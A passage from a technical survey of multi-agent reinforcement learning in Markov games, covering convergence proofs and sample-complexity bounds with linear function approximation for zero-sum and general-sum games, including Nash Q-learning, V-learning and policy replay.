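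The new element is $\theta_i$. With $\beta = 1$ it would simply equal the latest $w_i$, and the algorithm would reduce to DQN with a softmax policy and without a replay buffer. A small $\beta$ imitates the smoothed best response, but in parameter space. Averaging parameters averages the exponents of the softmax, so the new policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\theta_i}^{\,1-\beta}\;\sigma_\tau(q_{w_i})^{\,\beta}.$$

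The parameter update takes a geometric mean of the policies, whereas the tabular update takes an arithmetic mean. For example, halfway between the policies $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, the tabular update gives the first action probability 0.745 and the parameter update gives it 0.909. The tabular proof therefore does not cover the parameter update.

### A Lyapunov function for parameters

Fix a state and suppose the fast estimates are exact. Let $z_i$ be the vector of values that $\theta_i$ gives to player $i$'s actions, and let $X_i$ be the payoff matrix of the inner game. The slow update is then

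$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \beta\,\big[\,X_i\,\sigma_\tau(z_{-i}) - z_i\,\big].$$

If we could write $z_i = X_i\zeta_{-i}$, the vectors $\zeta_i$ would follow exactly the smoothed best-response update, and the regularised Nash gap of $\zeta$ would be the natural Lyapunov function.

Matching pennies shows two reasons this fails. For the first player, $X_1\zeta_2$ always has the form $(c,-c)$, so no vector $\zeta_2$ produces the estimates $(1,0)$. The estimates $(3,-3)$ require $\zeta_2(1)-\zeta_2(2)=3$, so at least one entry of $\zeta_2$ lies outside the interval from 0 to 1, which means $\zeta_2$ is not a probability distribution and has no entropy. The tabular method avoids both problems because it averages policies, which always produces another policy.

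A Moreau envelope extends a function $h$ beyond its domain by searching for a nearby point inside:

$$\min_u\Big\{h(u) + \frac{1}{2c}\|\zeta-u\|^2\Big\}.$$

It is smooth if $h$ is convex. This takes care of the entropy, but the distance to $\zeta$ still presupposes that $\zeta$ exists. Chen and colleagues therefore measure distance after applying the payoff matrix. Since $X_{-i}\zeta_i = z_{-i}$, the term $\|X_{-i}(\zeta_i-u)\|^2$ equals $\|z_{-i}-X_{-i}u\|^2$, and $\zeta$ drops out. The result is

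$$V(z_1,z_2) = \sum_i\min_u\max_{\mu}\Big\{(\mu-u)^\top z_i + \tau\mathcal H(\mu) - \tau\mathcal H(u) + \frac{1}{2c}\|z_{-i}-X_{-i}u\|^2\Big\},$$

where $\mu$ and $u$ range over probability distributions. This is defined for all real vectors. The distribution $u$ is a compromise: it should be close to the softmax of player $i$'s values, and it should also explain the opponent's values as payoffs against it. $V$ is zero exactly when the softmax policies do both perfectly, which is the limit of the tabular method.

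Along the flow, $V$ decreases for much the same reason as $G_\tau$. Let $u_i$ be the minimising distribution for player $i$. The inward terms contribute at most $-V$, and the mismatch between $u_i$ and the softmax policy contributes at most $2\sqrt{c/\tau}\,V$. What remains is

$$\big(\sigma_\tau(z_1)-u_1\big)^\top\big(X_1+X_2^\top\big)\big(\sigma_\tau(z_2)-u_2\big),$$

which vanishes because the game is zero-sum. With $c = \tau/64$, the flow lowers $V$ at a rate of at least $\tfrac34V$. Discrete steps and errors in $w_i$ use up part of this, and the paper proves shrinkage by $1-\beta/2$ per step plus error terms. (In one of these, which comes from the discrete steps, the printed inequality contains the length bound $L_b$ where the proof gives its square. The correction alters constants but leaves the bound polynomial.)

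### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption concerns exploration. Every pair of softmax policies must produce an irreducible, aperiodic chain, with a common bound on how fast it forgets its start. The smallest eigenvalue of each player's feature covariance must also stay above some $\lambda > 0$ for all such pairs. The radius must satisfy

$$M \ge \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt\lambda},$$

which guarantees that the ball contains the solution of every regression.

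As printed, the condition on $\lambda$ excludes a table with two or more actions, because large enough parameters make any action as rare as one likes. It can hold for other features, for instance if every feature direction also occurs in states where the player's actions share one feature vector. Chen and colleagues observe that projection keeps the parameters bounded and thus every action's probability positive, which suggests taking the smallest eigenvalue over policies in the ball only. But consider a table with one state and two actions. Even perfect coverage, $\lambda = ½$, requires a radius of $\sqrt2/(1-\gamma)$. A ball of that size contains the values $\pm1/(1-\gamma)$, for which the rarer action has probability

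$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2/((1-\gamma)\tau)}}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1$ this is $2\times10^{-9}$, and $\lambda$ cannot exceed it. A bound polynomial in $1/\lambda$ would then be exponential in $1/\tau$. Uniform exploration solved this problem for tables.

The second assumption, completeness for all policy pairs, is that player $i$'s expected target is linear in its own features for any two softmax policies and any clipped representable function. A table satisfies this, but for other features the condition is much stronger than single-agent completeness because the target depends on the opponent's policy. Suppose the opponent has two actions whose feature vectors differ in every state, and no two states have the same difference up to sign. The opponent's probability of the first action is then a different logistic function of $\theta_{-i}$ in each state, and these functions are linearly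 independent. As $\theta_{-i}$ varies, player $i$'s expected rewards therefore span at least as many dimensions as there are states where the opponent's action affects them, and player $i$ needs at least that many features. The required number of features can be much smaller only if feature differences repeat across states, as in state aggregation, or if the opponent's action affects player $i$'s rewards in few states.

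### The terms of the error bound

With constant step sizes, $T$ outer rounds and $K$ inner steps per round, the expected Nash gap of the final policies is at most a constant times the sum of the following terms. Here $m$ is the larger of the two players' action counts, and $z$ is the mixing time, which grows only logarithmically in $1/\beta$.

| Source of error | Term |
|---|---|
| Unfinished value iteration | $\dfrac{m^2T\gamma^{T-1}}{\tau^2(1-\gamma)^4}$ |
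| Softmax instead of exact best responses | $\dfrac{\tau\log m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ |
| Unfinished inner loop | $\dfrac{m^3K(1-\beta/2)^{(K-z-1)/2}}{\tau^3\lambda(1-\gamma)^7}$ |
| Sampling noise | $\dfrac{m^2z\sqrt\alpha}{\tau^{5/2}\lambda^{5/4}(1-\gamma)^{13/2}} + \dfrac{m^3z^2\alpha}{\tau^4\lambda^{5/2}(1-\gamma)^7}$ |
| Movement of the policies while $w_i$ tracks them | $\dfrac{m^3\,(\beta/\alpha)}{\tau^3\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^7} + \dfrac{m^5\,(\beta/\alpha)^2}{\tau^5\lambda^4(1-\gamma)^8}$ |

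Completeness removes the term for what the features cannot represent. A small fixed ratio $\beta/\alpha$ was enough in the tabular analysis, but here the ratio must shrink as the desired error shrinks, so the timescales must truly separate.

The paper states only that the sample requirement is polynomial. Balancing the terms for fixed $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $m$ gives $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon^7$ and $\beta/\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon^4$. The inner loop then needs about $1/\beta$ steps, which is of order $\varepsilon^{-11}$ up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many samples. Chen and colleagues say they do not believe their rate is tight.

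They also want to remove the projection, because its radius depends on unknown parameters of the game. Part of this objection is easy to answer. Under completeness, the regression solution has values of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ at every state-action pair, so the bound on its length holds with any weights. Uniform weights give a radius computable from the features alone, although the theorem's constants would have to be reworked.

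Removing the ball entirely is harder. For on-policy TD, Srikant and Ying and later Lee and Orabona showed that the inward drift can control the noise by itself. In the game, the ball also limits how deterministic the softmax can become, which preserves coverage. A proof without the ball would need another source of exploration, such as the uniform share in the extended tabular algorithm.

### Regret bounds with function approximation

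Other work on large zero-sum games bounds regret. Qiaomin Xie and colleagues (2020) extended optimistic least-squares value iteration to games with linear transitions and rewards. Their algorithm computes upper and lower confidence bounds on the values, and both players act on a correlated equilibrium of the matrix game these bounds define, so they must share a computation. Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu and Tiancheng Yu (2022) allowed more general function classes. They trained a main player alongside an exploiter, a second learner that looks for the main player's weaknesses, so the two sides run different algorithms.

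These methods explore deliberately, which is harder than learning under the assumption that every policy explores. But a regret bound controls an average over episodes and does not show that the current policies converge. In matching pennies, the policies circle the equilibrium without approaching it, although their average converges to it. With a table, one can store the average policy and use that. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to compute such an average for policies represented by neural networks.

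### How fast the last iterate can converge

Convergence of the policies in play has a price even in a matrix game with two actions each. Fiegel and colleagues prove this with the losses

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23-\epsilon & \tfrac13+\epsilon\\[2pt] \tfrac13 & \tfrac23\end{pmatrix},$$

which the row player wants to keep low and the column player wants to raise. Each entry is the probability of a loss of 1. The column player's equilibrium policy is $(½,½)$ for every $\epsilon$. The row player's depends on $\epsilon$: it puts 0.59 on the first row for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 0.43 for $\epsilon = -0.05$. But against $(½,½)$, both rows lose with probability ½ whatever $\epsilon$ is, so the row player learns nothing from an opponent who plays the equilibrium.

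If the column player deviates by $\delta$, the losses provide about $(\delta\epsilon)^2$ of information per round about the sign of $\epsilon$. If the Nash gap falls as $t^{-\rho}$, the column player may deviate only by about $t^{-\rho}$, and after $T$ rounds the row player must detect an $\epsilon$ of about $T^{-\rho}$. The total information is then of order $T\cdot T^{-2\rho}\cdot T^{-2\rho}$, which stays above a constant only if $\rho \le 1/4$. The gap of the average policies can fall as $T^{-1/2}$. The lower bound of order $T^{-1/4}$ applies to the root-mean-square gap. For the expected gap, the lower bound is of order $T^{-1/3}$, because rare, large deviations add less to the expected gap than frequent, small ones that provide the same information. Fiegel and colleagues match both rates up to logarithmic factors.

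The bound assumes that the row player does not see the opponent's actions. A player who saw them could estimate every payoff and achieve a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, so the slower rate comes from learning independently rather than from the game.

For tabular Markov games, Yuheng Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves a rate of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, with high probability at all times at once. The best earlier guarantee of this form had an exponent just below $1/9$. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bound suggests that the exponent cannot be improved. The table compares the results for independent learners, without logarithms and constants of the game:

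| Result | Setting | Samples for a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, softmax exploration | table | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ on top of the smoothing bias |
| Chen and colleagues, added uniform exploration | table | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |
| Zhang | table | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, lower bound | matrix game | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ in root mean square |
| Chen and colleagues, two timescales | linear features, fixed $\lambda$ | $\varepsilon^{-11}$ |

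Zhang starts from an inequality that follows from Shapley's contraction. For any value estimate $v$, scaled so that all values lie between 0 and 1, the largest Nash gap over starting states is at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\text{largest gap in any state's matrix game} + \|Bv-v\|_\infty\big).$$

The algorithm reduces both terms together. A logarithmic barrier keeps action probabilities away from zero. The algorithm changes the values that define the matrix games only by small clipped amounts, and only after collecting at least one new transition from every state, so each policy gets an update before its game changes. The proof assumes that under every pair of policies, the expected time to reach any state from any other is bounded.

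This schedule depends on having a table. If there are more states than the players can visit, they never collect a transition from every state, so the values never change. If the states shared parameters, an update at one state would also change the policies at others whose games had supplied no new data.

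## General-sum games and many agents

In a general-sum game, the players' rewards need not sum to zero. The zero-sum proofs relied on the value of a matrix game changing by no more than the largest change in any entry. Equilibrium values in general-sum games lack this property, so the contraction argument does not carry over.

### An equilibrium value that jumps

Suppose player 1 has only one action, while player 2 chooses left or right:

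| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| payoff to player 1 | 1 | 0 |
| payoff to player 2 | $e$ | 0 |

If $e > 0$, player 2 plays left and player 1 receives 1. If $e < 0$, player 2 plays right and player 1 receives 0. At $e = 0$ every mixture of left and right is an equilibrium, so player 1's value can be anything from 0 to 1. Moving $e$ from −0.001 to 0.001 changes one entry by 0.002 and player 1's equilibrium value by 1. If the players face this decision forever with $\gamma = 0.9$ and always play the single-round equilibrium, player 1's discounted value jumps by 10.

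With a table, the jump is mostly harmless because the estimate of $e$ converges, so it eventually has the right sign unless $e$ is exactly zero. With features, some error can remain however much data the players collect, and it can give the estimate the wrong sign. For example, if the true $e$ is −0.001 but the best fit to player 2's payoffs puts it at +0.005, player 1's estimated value is 1 instead of 0. This error then enters the targets of every state that leads to this one.

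Small errors in the payoffs, however, change the gain from a deviation only slightly. If every estimated payoff is within $\eta$ of the truth, an equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2\eta$-equilibrium of the real one, because the gain from a deviation is a difference of two payoffs. In the example, player 2 loses only 0.001 by playing left. An algorithm can therefore aim for strategies from which no player gains much by deviating, even where it cannot find the right values, and most of the positive results below are of this kind.

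### Nash Q-learning

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman generalised minimax Q-learning directly. In Nash Q-learning, each player keeps a table over joint actions for every player, itself included, and updates

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,\mathbf a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\,N_i(s') - Q_i(s,\mathbf a)\,\big],$$

where $N_i(s')$ is player $i$'s payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game that the tables define at $s'$. Their convergence theorem of 2003 needs one of two conditions. Either every matrix game that arises during learning has a shared optimum, a joint action that gives all players their highest payoff at once, or every one has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no player loses when the others deviate. The players must also use that equilibrium in their updates.

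These conditions restore the missing inequality. At a shared optimum, player $i$'s value is the largest entry of its table, and a maximum never changes by more than the entries do. For saddle points, let $\sigma$ be the saddle point of $Q$ and $\tau$ that of $Q'$, and let no entry differ by more than $\eta$. Then

$$Q_i(\sigma) \le Q_i(\sigma_i,\tau_{-i}) \le Q_i'(\sigma_i,\tau_{-i}) + \eta \le Q_i'(\tau) + \eta.$$

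The first step holds because player $i$ is not hurt when the others deviate from $\sigma$, and the last because player $i$ cannot gain by deviating from $\tau$.

Both arguments compare two games of the same type. In the example, left is a shared optimum when $e > 0$, and right is a saddle point when $e < 0$. Each game is acceptable on its own, but the type changes as $e$ crosses zero, and neither inequality covers a comparison between the two types. Zero-sum games always have saddle points, and games with identical rewards always have a shared optimum if all the tables start out equal. For other games, there is usually no way to check in advance which matrix games will arise during learning.

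*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of Nash Q-learning with linear features that Pedro Cisneros-Velarde and Sanmi Koyejo proposed in 2023. The algorithm works on episodes of fixed length and has a regret bound that depends on the number of features. But it must solve for a Nash equilibrium at every stage of every episode, using Q-values that contain approximation error, and even a small error can make the computed equilibrium jump.

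### Smoothing the equilibrium

In a quantal-response equilibrium, every player uses a smoothed best response to the others, most commonly the softmax with temperature $\tau$ from the previous section. Player 2 then plays left with probability $1/(1+e^{-x/\tau})$, where $x$ is now player 2's payoff from left. With $\tau = 0.1$, moving $x$ from −0.001 to 0.001 changes player 1's value from 0.4975 to 0.5025, whereas with an exact best response it would change from 0 to 1.

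Smoothing alone does not make the equilibrium unique. If two players each receive 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, there are three quantal-response equilibria at $\tau = 0.25$, in which each player chooses the first action with probability 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 respectively. Gonzales and colleagues therefore add risk aversion by having each player also guard against an imagined adversary who incurs a penalty for shifting the other players' action probabilities. With enough smoothing and risk aversion, the equilibrium is tractable to compute, and they prove that the resulting policies are Lipschitz in the estimated payoffs.

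Lipschitz continuity limits how much one stage can amplify an error, but it does not restore the contraction. Suppose player 1's payoffs differ by at most 1 and every entry of both tables changes by at most $\eta$. Player 2's probability of playing left can then change by up to $\eta/(2\tau)$, and player 1's value by up to $\eta\,(1 + 1/(2\tau))$. After discounting by $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound on the change in value is below $\eta$ only if $\tau > 4.5$. At $\tau = 4.5$, a player choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0 takes the better action only 56% of the time.

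Gonzales and colleagues do not need a contraction because they work with episodes of $H$ steps. After $K$ episodes, their regret bound has a term of order $B\sqrt{Kd^3H^3}$, multiplied by a constant for sensitivity to risk, where $B$ grows with the temperature. Further terms, proportional to $K$, account for errors in the risk estimates and the equilibrium solver. In experiments on coordination tasks, their agents did about as well as Nash-based agents with their training partners and were much more robust with unfamiliar partners. Their Q-functions take the joint action as input, so a table would need a separate feature for every pair of state and joint action.

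### Stationary equilibria are hard even in a table

Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even without function approximation. It is PPAD-hard for a single two-player matrix game, which means it is at least as hard as finding the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees, a problem for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Learning a Nash equilibrium can also take a number of samples exponential in the number of players, as *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out.

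A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action instead of following it. The distribution may correlate the players' choices. In a matrix game, a CCE is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium, because linear programming finds one efficiently. This gives some reason to hope that the same relaxation helps in tabular Markov games, but does not prove it.

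Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that computing an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy. A stationary policy depends on the current state but not on the time. When players take turns, only one of them acts in each state, so there is nothing to correlate and the CCE is a Nash equilibrium. The matrix game at each state is also trivial, because the player whose turn it is takes its best action. The problem is hard because the best action in one state depends on the policies in other states, which depend in turn on the policy in that state. A single agent faces the same circular dependence, but the contraction of the Bellman operator resolves it.

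Policies that depend on the time break the loop. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, everything after step 44 is worth less than 0.1 in total, so the players can treat the game as an episode of 44 steps and work backwards from the end. Let $g_h$ be the most that any player can gain by deviating from step $h$ onwards, and suppose that the players choose a $\rho$-approximate CCE at each state of step $h$, given the values of the policies they have already fixed for later steps. Then

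$$g_h \le g_{h+1} + \rho,$$

so the total gain is at most $H\rho$. The argument only ever evaluates policies that are already fixed. It doesn't matter which equilibrium the players choose at each state, or whether its value would jump if the payoffs changed slightly.

### V-learning

Players can reach a CCE without solving for one. Suppose they play a matrix game for $T$ rounds with policies $\mu^1,\dots,\mu^T$, and that for every player $i$ and action $a$

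$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[\,u_i(a,\mu^t_{-i}) - u_i(\mu^t)\,\big] \le \rho,$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. The left side is player $i$'s average regret for not having played $a$ throughout. It is also what player $i$ would gain by switching to $a$ if the players drew a round $t$ at random and all played their policies from that round. This random draw is therefore a $\rho$-approximate CCE. Bandit algorithms achieve small regret against any sequence of opponents' moves, and each player needs to see only its own action and payoff.

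V-learning does this at every state. Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu introduced it for zero-sum games in 2020, and several groups extended it to general-sum games the following year. Each player stores a value $V_i(s)$ for each state and step, and runs a separate bandit algorithm there. At the $n$-th visit it updates

$$V_i(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_n)V_i(s) + \alpha_n\,[\,r_i + V_i(s') + \text{bonus}\,], \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n},$$

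and passes the same reward and next value to the bandit algorithm at $s$. No player stores Q-values for joint actions. For $S$ states the method needs about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the largest number of actions that any one player has. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, but $A$ is 5, and even the sum of their action counts is only 50. The policy that V-learning outputs depends on the history of play. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang gave the first method that avoids the exponential cost and outputs a Markov CCE, which depends only on the state and the step.

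### Where V-learning needs the table

A bandit algorithm at state $s$ learns only from visits to $s$. With more states than episodes, most of these algorithms would get one round of data or none. A single learner could share parameters across states, but its guarantee would have to hold at each state separately. The known algorithms for linear features bound the regret averaged over a fixed distribution of states, as Wang and colleagues explain, whereas a player who deviates may reach quite different states. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, Cui, Zhang and Du (2023) say that whether a suitable learner exists is largely an open problem.

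The value update also depends on the table. It averages the targets from successive visits to one entry, but with overlapping features each update would also change the values of other states.

Stored data also go out of date. A single agent running LSVI-UCB can reuse an old transition from $(s,a)$ because the next-state probabilities have not changed, and it can recompute the target with its latest value estimate. But if player $i$'s features describe only the state and its own action, the next-state probabilities given $(s,a_i)$ depend on the other players' policies. Once those policies change, player $i$'s old transitions come, in effect, from a different decision process.

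### Separate linear classes and policy replay

Cui and colleagues give each player its own features $x_i(s,a_i)$. They assume that if the others follow a fixed policy $\pi_{-i}$, then for any function $V$ of the next state

$$\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[\,r_i(s,\mathbf a) + V(s')\,\big] = x_i(s,a_i)^\top\theta,$$

where $\theta$ may depend on $\pi_{-i}$ and $V$. Each player then faces a linear MDP as long as the others hold still. For a table this takes $SA_i$ features.

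Their algorithm stores old policies instead of old data, a technique that they call policy replay. It works backwards from step $H$ to step 1, and at each step $h$ runs many rounds of the following procedure:

1. To collect data for player $i$, all players replay randomly chosen stored policies for the first $h-1$ steps. At step $h$ player $i$ takes its action from the stored policy, and the others follow their current policies.
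2. Player $i$ regresses its reward plus the next state's value on its features and adds a covariance bonus. The data are fresh and the later policies are fixed, so every sample has the same target function.
3. The fit estimates the payoff of every action in every state. The player can therefore use an ordinary exponential-weights rule, which needs the payoffs of all its actions, and does not need a bandit algorithm.

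In principle, each state still has its own learner. The learner's policy is a formula in the stored regression weights, so a player can compute it on reaching the state, without a table. The average of the policies over the rounds is an approximate CCE for step $h$. After step 1, the players run the new policy and add it to the stored set once running it has yielded enough information about poorly covered features.

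The method finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate Markov CCE for $m$ players in about

$$\frac{m^4H^{10}d^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

episodes, up to logarithms, where $d$ is the largest number of features of any player. If the linear model is off by $\nu$, a further gap of at most $4\nu$ remains. The fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$ arises because the exponential-weights rule needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and each round needs a fresh dataset of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

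The bound is now polynomial in the number of players, but it is still very large. With two players, ten steps, ten features and $\varepsilon = 1$, it is $1.6\times10^{15}$, ignoring constants. For a table with 100 states and five actions, the factor $d^4$ is about $6\times10^{10}$. Cui and colleagues designed a version of the algorithm for tables, and its bound has the factor $S^2A = 50{,}000$ instead.

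### What each class must represent

The linear model has to hold even as the other players change their policies, which is a stronger assumption in some games than in others. In a congestion game, each player picks a set of facilities, such as roads, and the payoff from each facility depends on how many players use it. Cui and colleagues use one feature per facility, equal to 1 if the player's set includes it. The player's expected payoff is the sum of one parameter per chosen facility, and only these parameters change when the other players change their policies. With 20 facilities, 20 features are enough to represent the expected payoffs of up to about a million actions.

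A congestion game has only one state. Wang and colleagues show that with more states the assumption can become very restrictive. Suppose the model must hold for every policy of the other players, and take two such policies that differ only at state $s^*$, where the difference affects where player $i$ goes next. The parameter vectors for these two policies give equal predictions at every other state and different ones at $s^*$. Their difference is therefore orthogonal to all of player $i$'s features at the other states but not to all of those at $s^*$, so at least one feature vector at $s^*$ lies outside the span of those at the other states. With $d$ features there can be at most $d$ such states for each player, and at most $dm$ in all. At every other state the players' actions have no effect on the transitions. Wang and colleagues call such a game "essentially tabular".

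They therefore require linearity only for linear argmax policies, in which each player takes the action with the highest $x_i(s,a_i)^\top w$ for some weight vector $w$. This restriction saves features only in the same special cases as for the softmax policies of the previous section, such as state aggregation. To see why, suppose there are two players and finitely many states, and player 2 has two actions. Player 2's choice in state $s$ depends on the sign of $\Delta_s^\top w$, where $\Delta_s$ is the difference between the two actions' feature vectors. If no two of these differences are parallel, some $w$ makes $\Delta_s^\top w$ zero only at $s^*$. Moving $w$ slightly to either side then changes player 2's action only at $s^*$, so the previous argument applies.

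Cui and colleagues need the model to hold only for the policies their algorithm evaluates. This set is finite, and the argument above does not rule out the assumption. But the set depends on the data, so nobody can check the assumption before running the algorithm.

### Fewer samples and other settings

Wang and colleagues reach the better rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ with a similar replay scheme. Their method is more efficient partly because the players compute new policies only when the states visited since the last update have added enough new information, so the number of updates grows logarithmically with the number of episodes. It also uses a single noisy sample per round instead of a whole dataset. Each player adds a random vector to its accumulated weights and takes the action that is best for the perturbed weights, which keeps every policy a linear argmax policy or an average of such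 policies.

The drawback is a factor of $A^5$ in the bound, which arises because each player tries its own actions uniformly at random. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is smaller than that of Cui and colleagues when $A^5 < m^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$. For two players, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, this holds for up to eight actions. In the congestion game with a million actions, the factor would be $10^{30}$.

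*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) combines a $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate with only logarithmic dependence on $A$. The earlier proof needed a fixed upper bound on each policy's gap, which is hard to get without uniform exploration. The new proof works with a random bound, as long as its average is small. By Markov's inequality, the bound from a single run of the subroutine exceeds twice that average at a given state with probability at most ½. The players repeat the subroutine and, at each state, keep the run with the smallest estimated gap. After 20 runs, the probability that every bound exceeds twice the average is at most about one in a million. All players must keep the same run, because each player's regret was measured against the policies the others used in it. The sample complexity bound also contains the logarithm of the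 number of states.

*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (2024) assumes a simulator that can return to any state the players have visited and achieves similar rates. It lists as an open problem whether an algorithm can achieve the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate without a polynomial dependence on $A$ or a logarithmic dependence on the number of states.

In a robust Markov game, each player plans for the worst transition probabilities within some distance of a nominal model. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, extend the separate linear classes to this setting, with total variation as the distance. For a nominal distribution $P$ and radius $\sigma$, the worst expected value of $V$ is

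$$\max_z\big\{\,\mathbb E_P[\min(V,z)] - \sigma\,(z-\min V)\,\big\},$$

with $z$ between the smallest and the largest value of $V$. For each fixed $z$ the expectation is linear in the features, since $\min(V,z)$ is just another function of the next state, but the maximum over $z$ is not. The robust update therefore leaves the linear class even when the nominal game is exactly linear, and the proof has to control the extra error. With a simulator that can start in any state, the method needs about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples. Gai and Shi assume linearity for all joint policies, so the limit of $dm$ states where actions affect the transitions applies to their nominal game.

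The methods for separate linear classes use bonuses to explore, and bonuses are hard to construct for a neural network. *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) biases the model instead. In a zero-sum matrix game, the players compute an equilibrium of the current model. They then refit the model by minimising the squared error on the data minus a multiple of the players' potential gain from deviating from that equilibrium. This makes the model as favourable to a deviation as the data allow, and the players test it by sampling the best responses under it. If the predicted gain is not real, the new samples reduce it in the next fit.

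For general-sum games, Yang and colleagues prove a near-optimal bound when the transition model is linear in $d$ unknown parameters. The bound grows only linearly with the number of players for a fixed $d$, but $d$ may also depend on that number. In the tabular case, the standard form of this model has a parameter for every combination of state, joint action and next state, so $d$ grows exponentially with the number of players.

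The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Result | What must be linear | Equilibrium | Episodes or simulator samples | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | nothing (table) | CCE, depends on history | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | one bandit update per visited state |
| Cui and colleagues | each player's targets, for the policies evaluated | Markov CCE | $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ | regressions and exponential weights |
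| Wang and colleagues | the same, for linear argmax policies | Markov CCE | $m^2H^6d^4A^5/\varepsilon^2$ | polynomial time |
| *Refined Sample Complexity* | the same, for policies the algorithm may output | Markov CCE | polynomial in $m$, $H$ and $d$, times $1/\varepsilon^2$ | bonus needs a maximum over all state-action pairs |
| *RL in Markov Games* | each player's targets | CCE | $m^2H^6d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | needs a simulator for visited states |
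| Gai and Shi | nominal model, for all joint policies | robust CCE | $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ | needs a simulator for any state |
| Yang and colleagues | model of the joint transitions | CCE | $mH^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | equilibrium of the fitted model in each round |

### Learning in phases

Players who want a Nash equilibrium rather than a CCE can make the environment stationary by agreeing to keep their policies fixed for a time. Decentralised Q-learning, published by Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel in 2017, does this by dividing time into long exploration phases. Within a phase, each player follows a fixed deterministic policy, except for occasional random actions, and runs ordinary Q-learning on a table of states and its own actions. At the end of the phase, the player checks whether its policy is a best reply according to the table, up to a tolerance. If not, it switches to a best reply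 with some probability and otherwise keeps its old policy.

Each player faces a fixed decision process during a phase, so the single-agent theorem applies. If the phases are long enough, the check is almost always correct, and the joint policy moves randomly through best replies among finitely many possibilities. In weakly acyclic games, which include potential games, every joint policy can reach an equilibrium through some sequence of single-player best replies. The players therefore eventually reach an equilibrium, and with long phases they stay there with probability close to 1.

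With features, the proof would need a replacement for the Q-learning theorem inside each phase, because linear Q-learning with a fixed exploratory policy may diverge or have several solutions. It would also need very accurate estimates. Let $\bar\delta$ be the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best one, over all states and all policies of the others. If the estimates are off by up to $\eta$, the tolerance must be at least $2\eta$ to accept every best reply and less than $\bar\delta - 2\eta$ to reject everything else. Both are possible only if

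$$\eta < \bar\delta/4.$$

A table meets this condition once the phases are long enough and random actions are rare enough, but longer phases do not remove the approximation error that comes from using features. In the opening example with $e = 0.001$, the error in player 2's estimates would have to be below 0.00025 to meet the condition.

Cui and colleagues avoid this requirement in potential games with separate linear classes. In each round, every player learns an approximate best reply while the others keep their policies fixed. Only the player with the largest estimated gain then switches, provided the gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. Each switch raises the potential by order $\varepsilon$, and the potential cannot exceed $mH$, so the process takes at most about $mH/\varepsilon$ rounds. The players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium after about $m^2H^7d^4/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. They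 don't need to identify an exact best reply, so a small approximation error only enlarges the final gap.

Learning in phases requires the players to synchronize. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, removes the phases for games in which each player's actions affect only its own local state, although its reward may depend on everyone's states and actions. Each player updates its policy after every step, but changes it so little that the data stay close to what a fixed policy would produce. The average regret after $T$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which again yields an approximate CCE. Computing a stationary Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even in these games, and Etesami proves convergence to an approximate one only under an additional stability condition. The method estimates transition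 probabilities from counts of local states and actions, so each player still needs a table.
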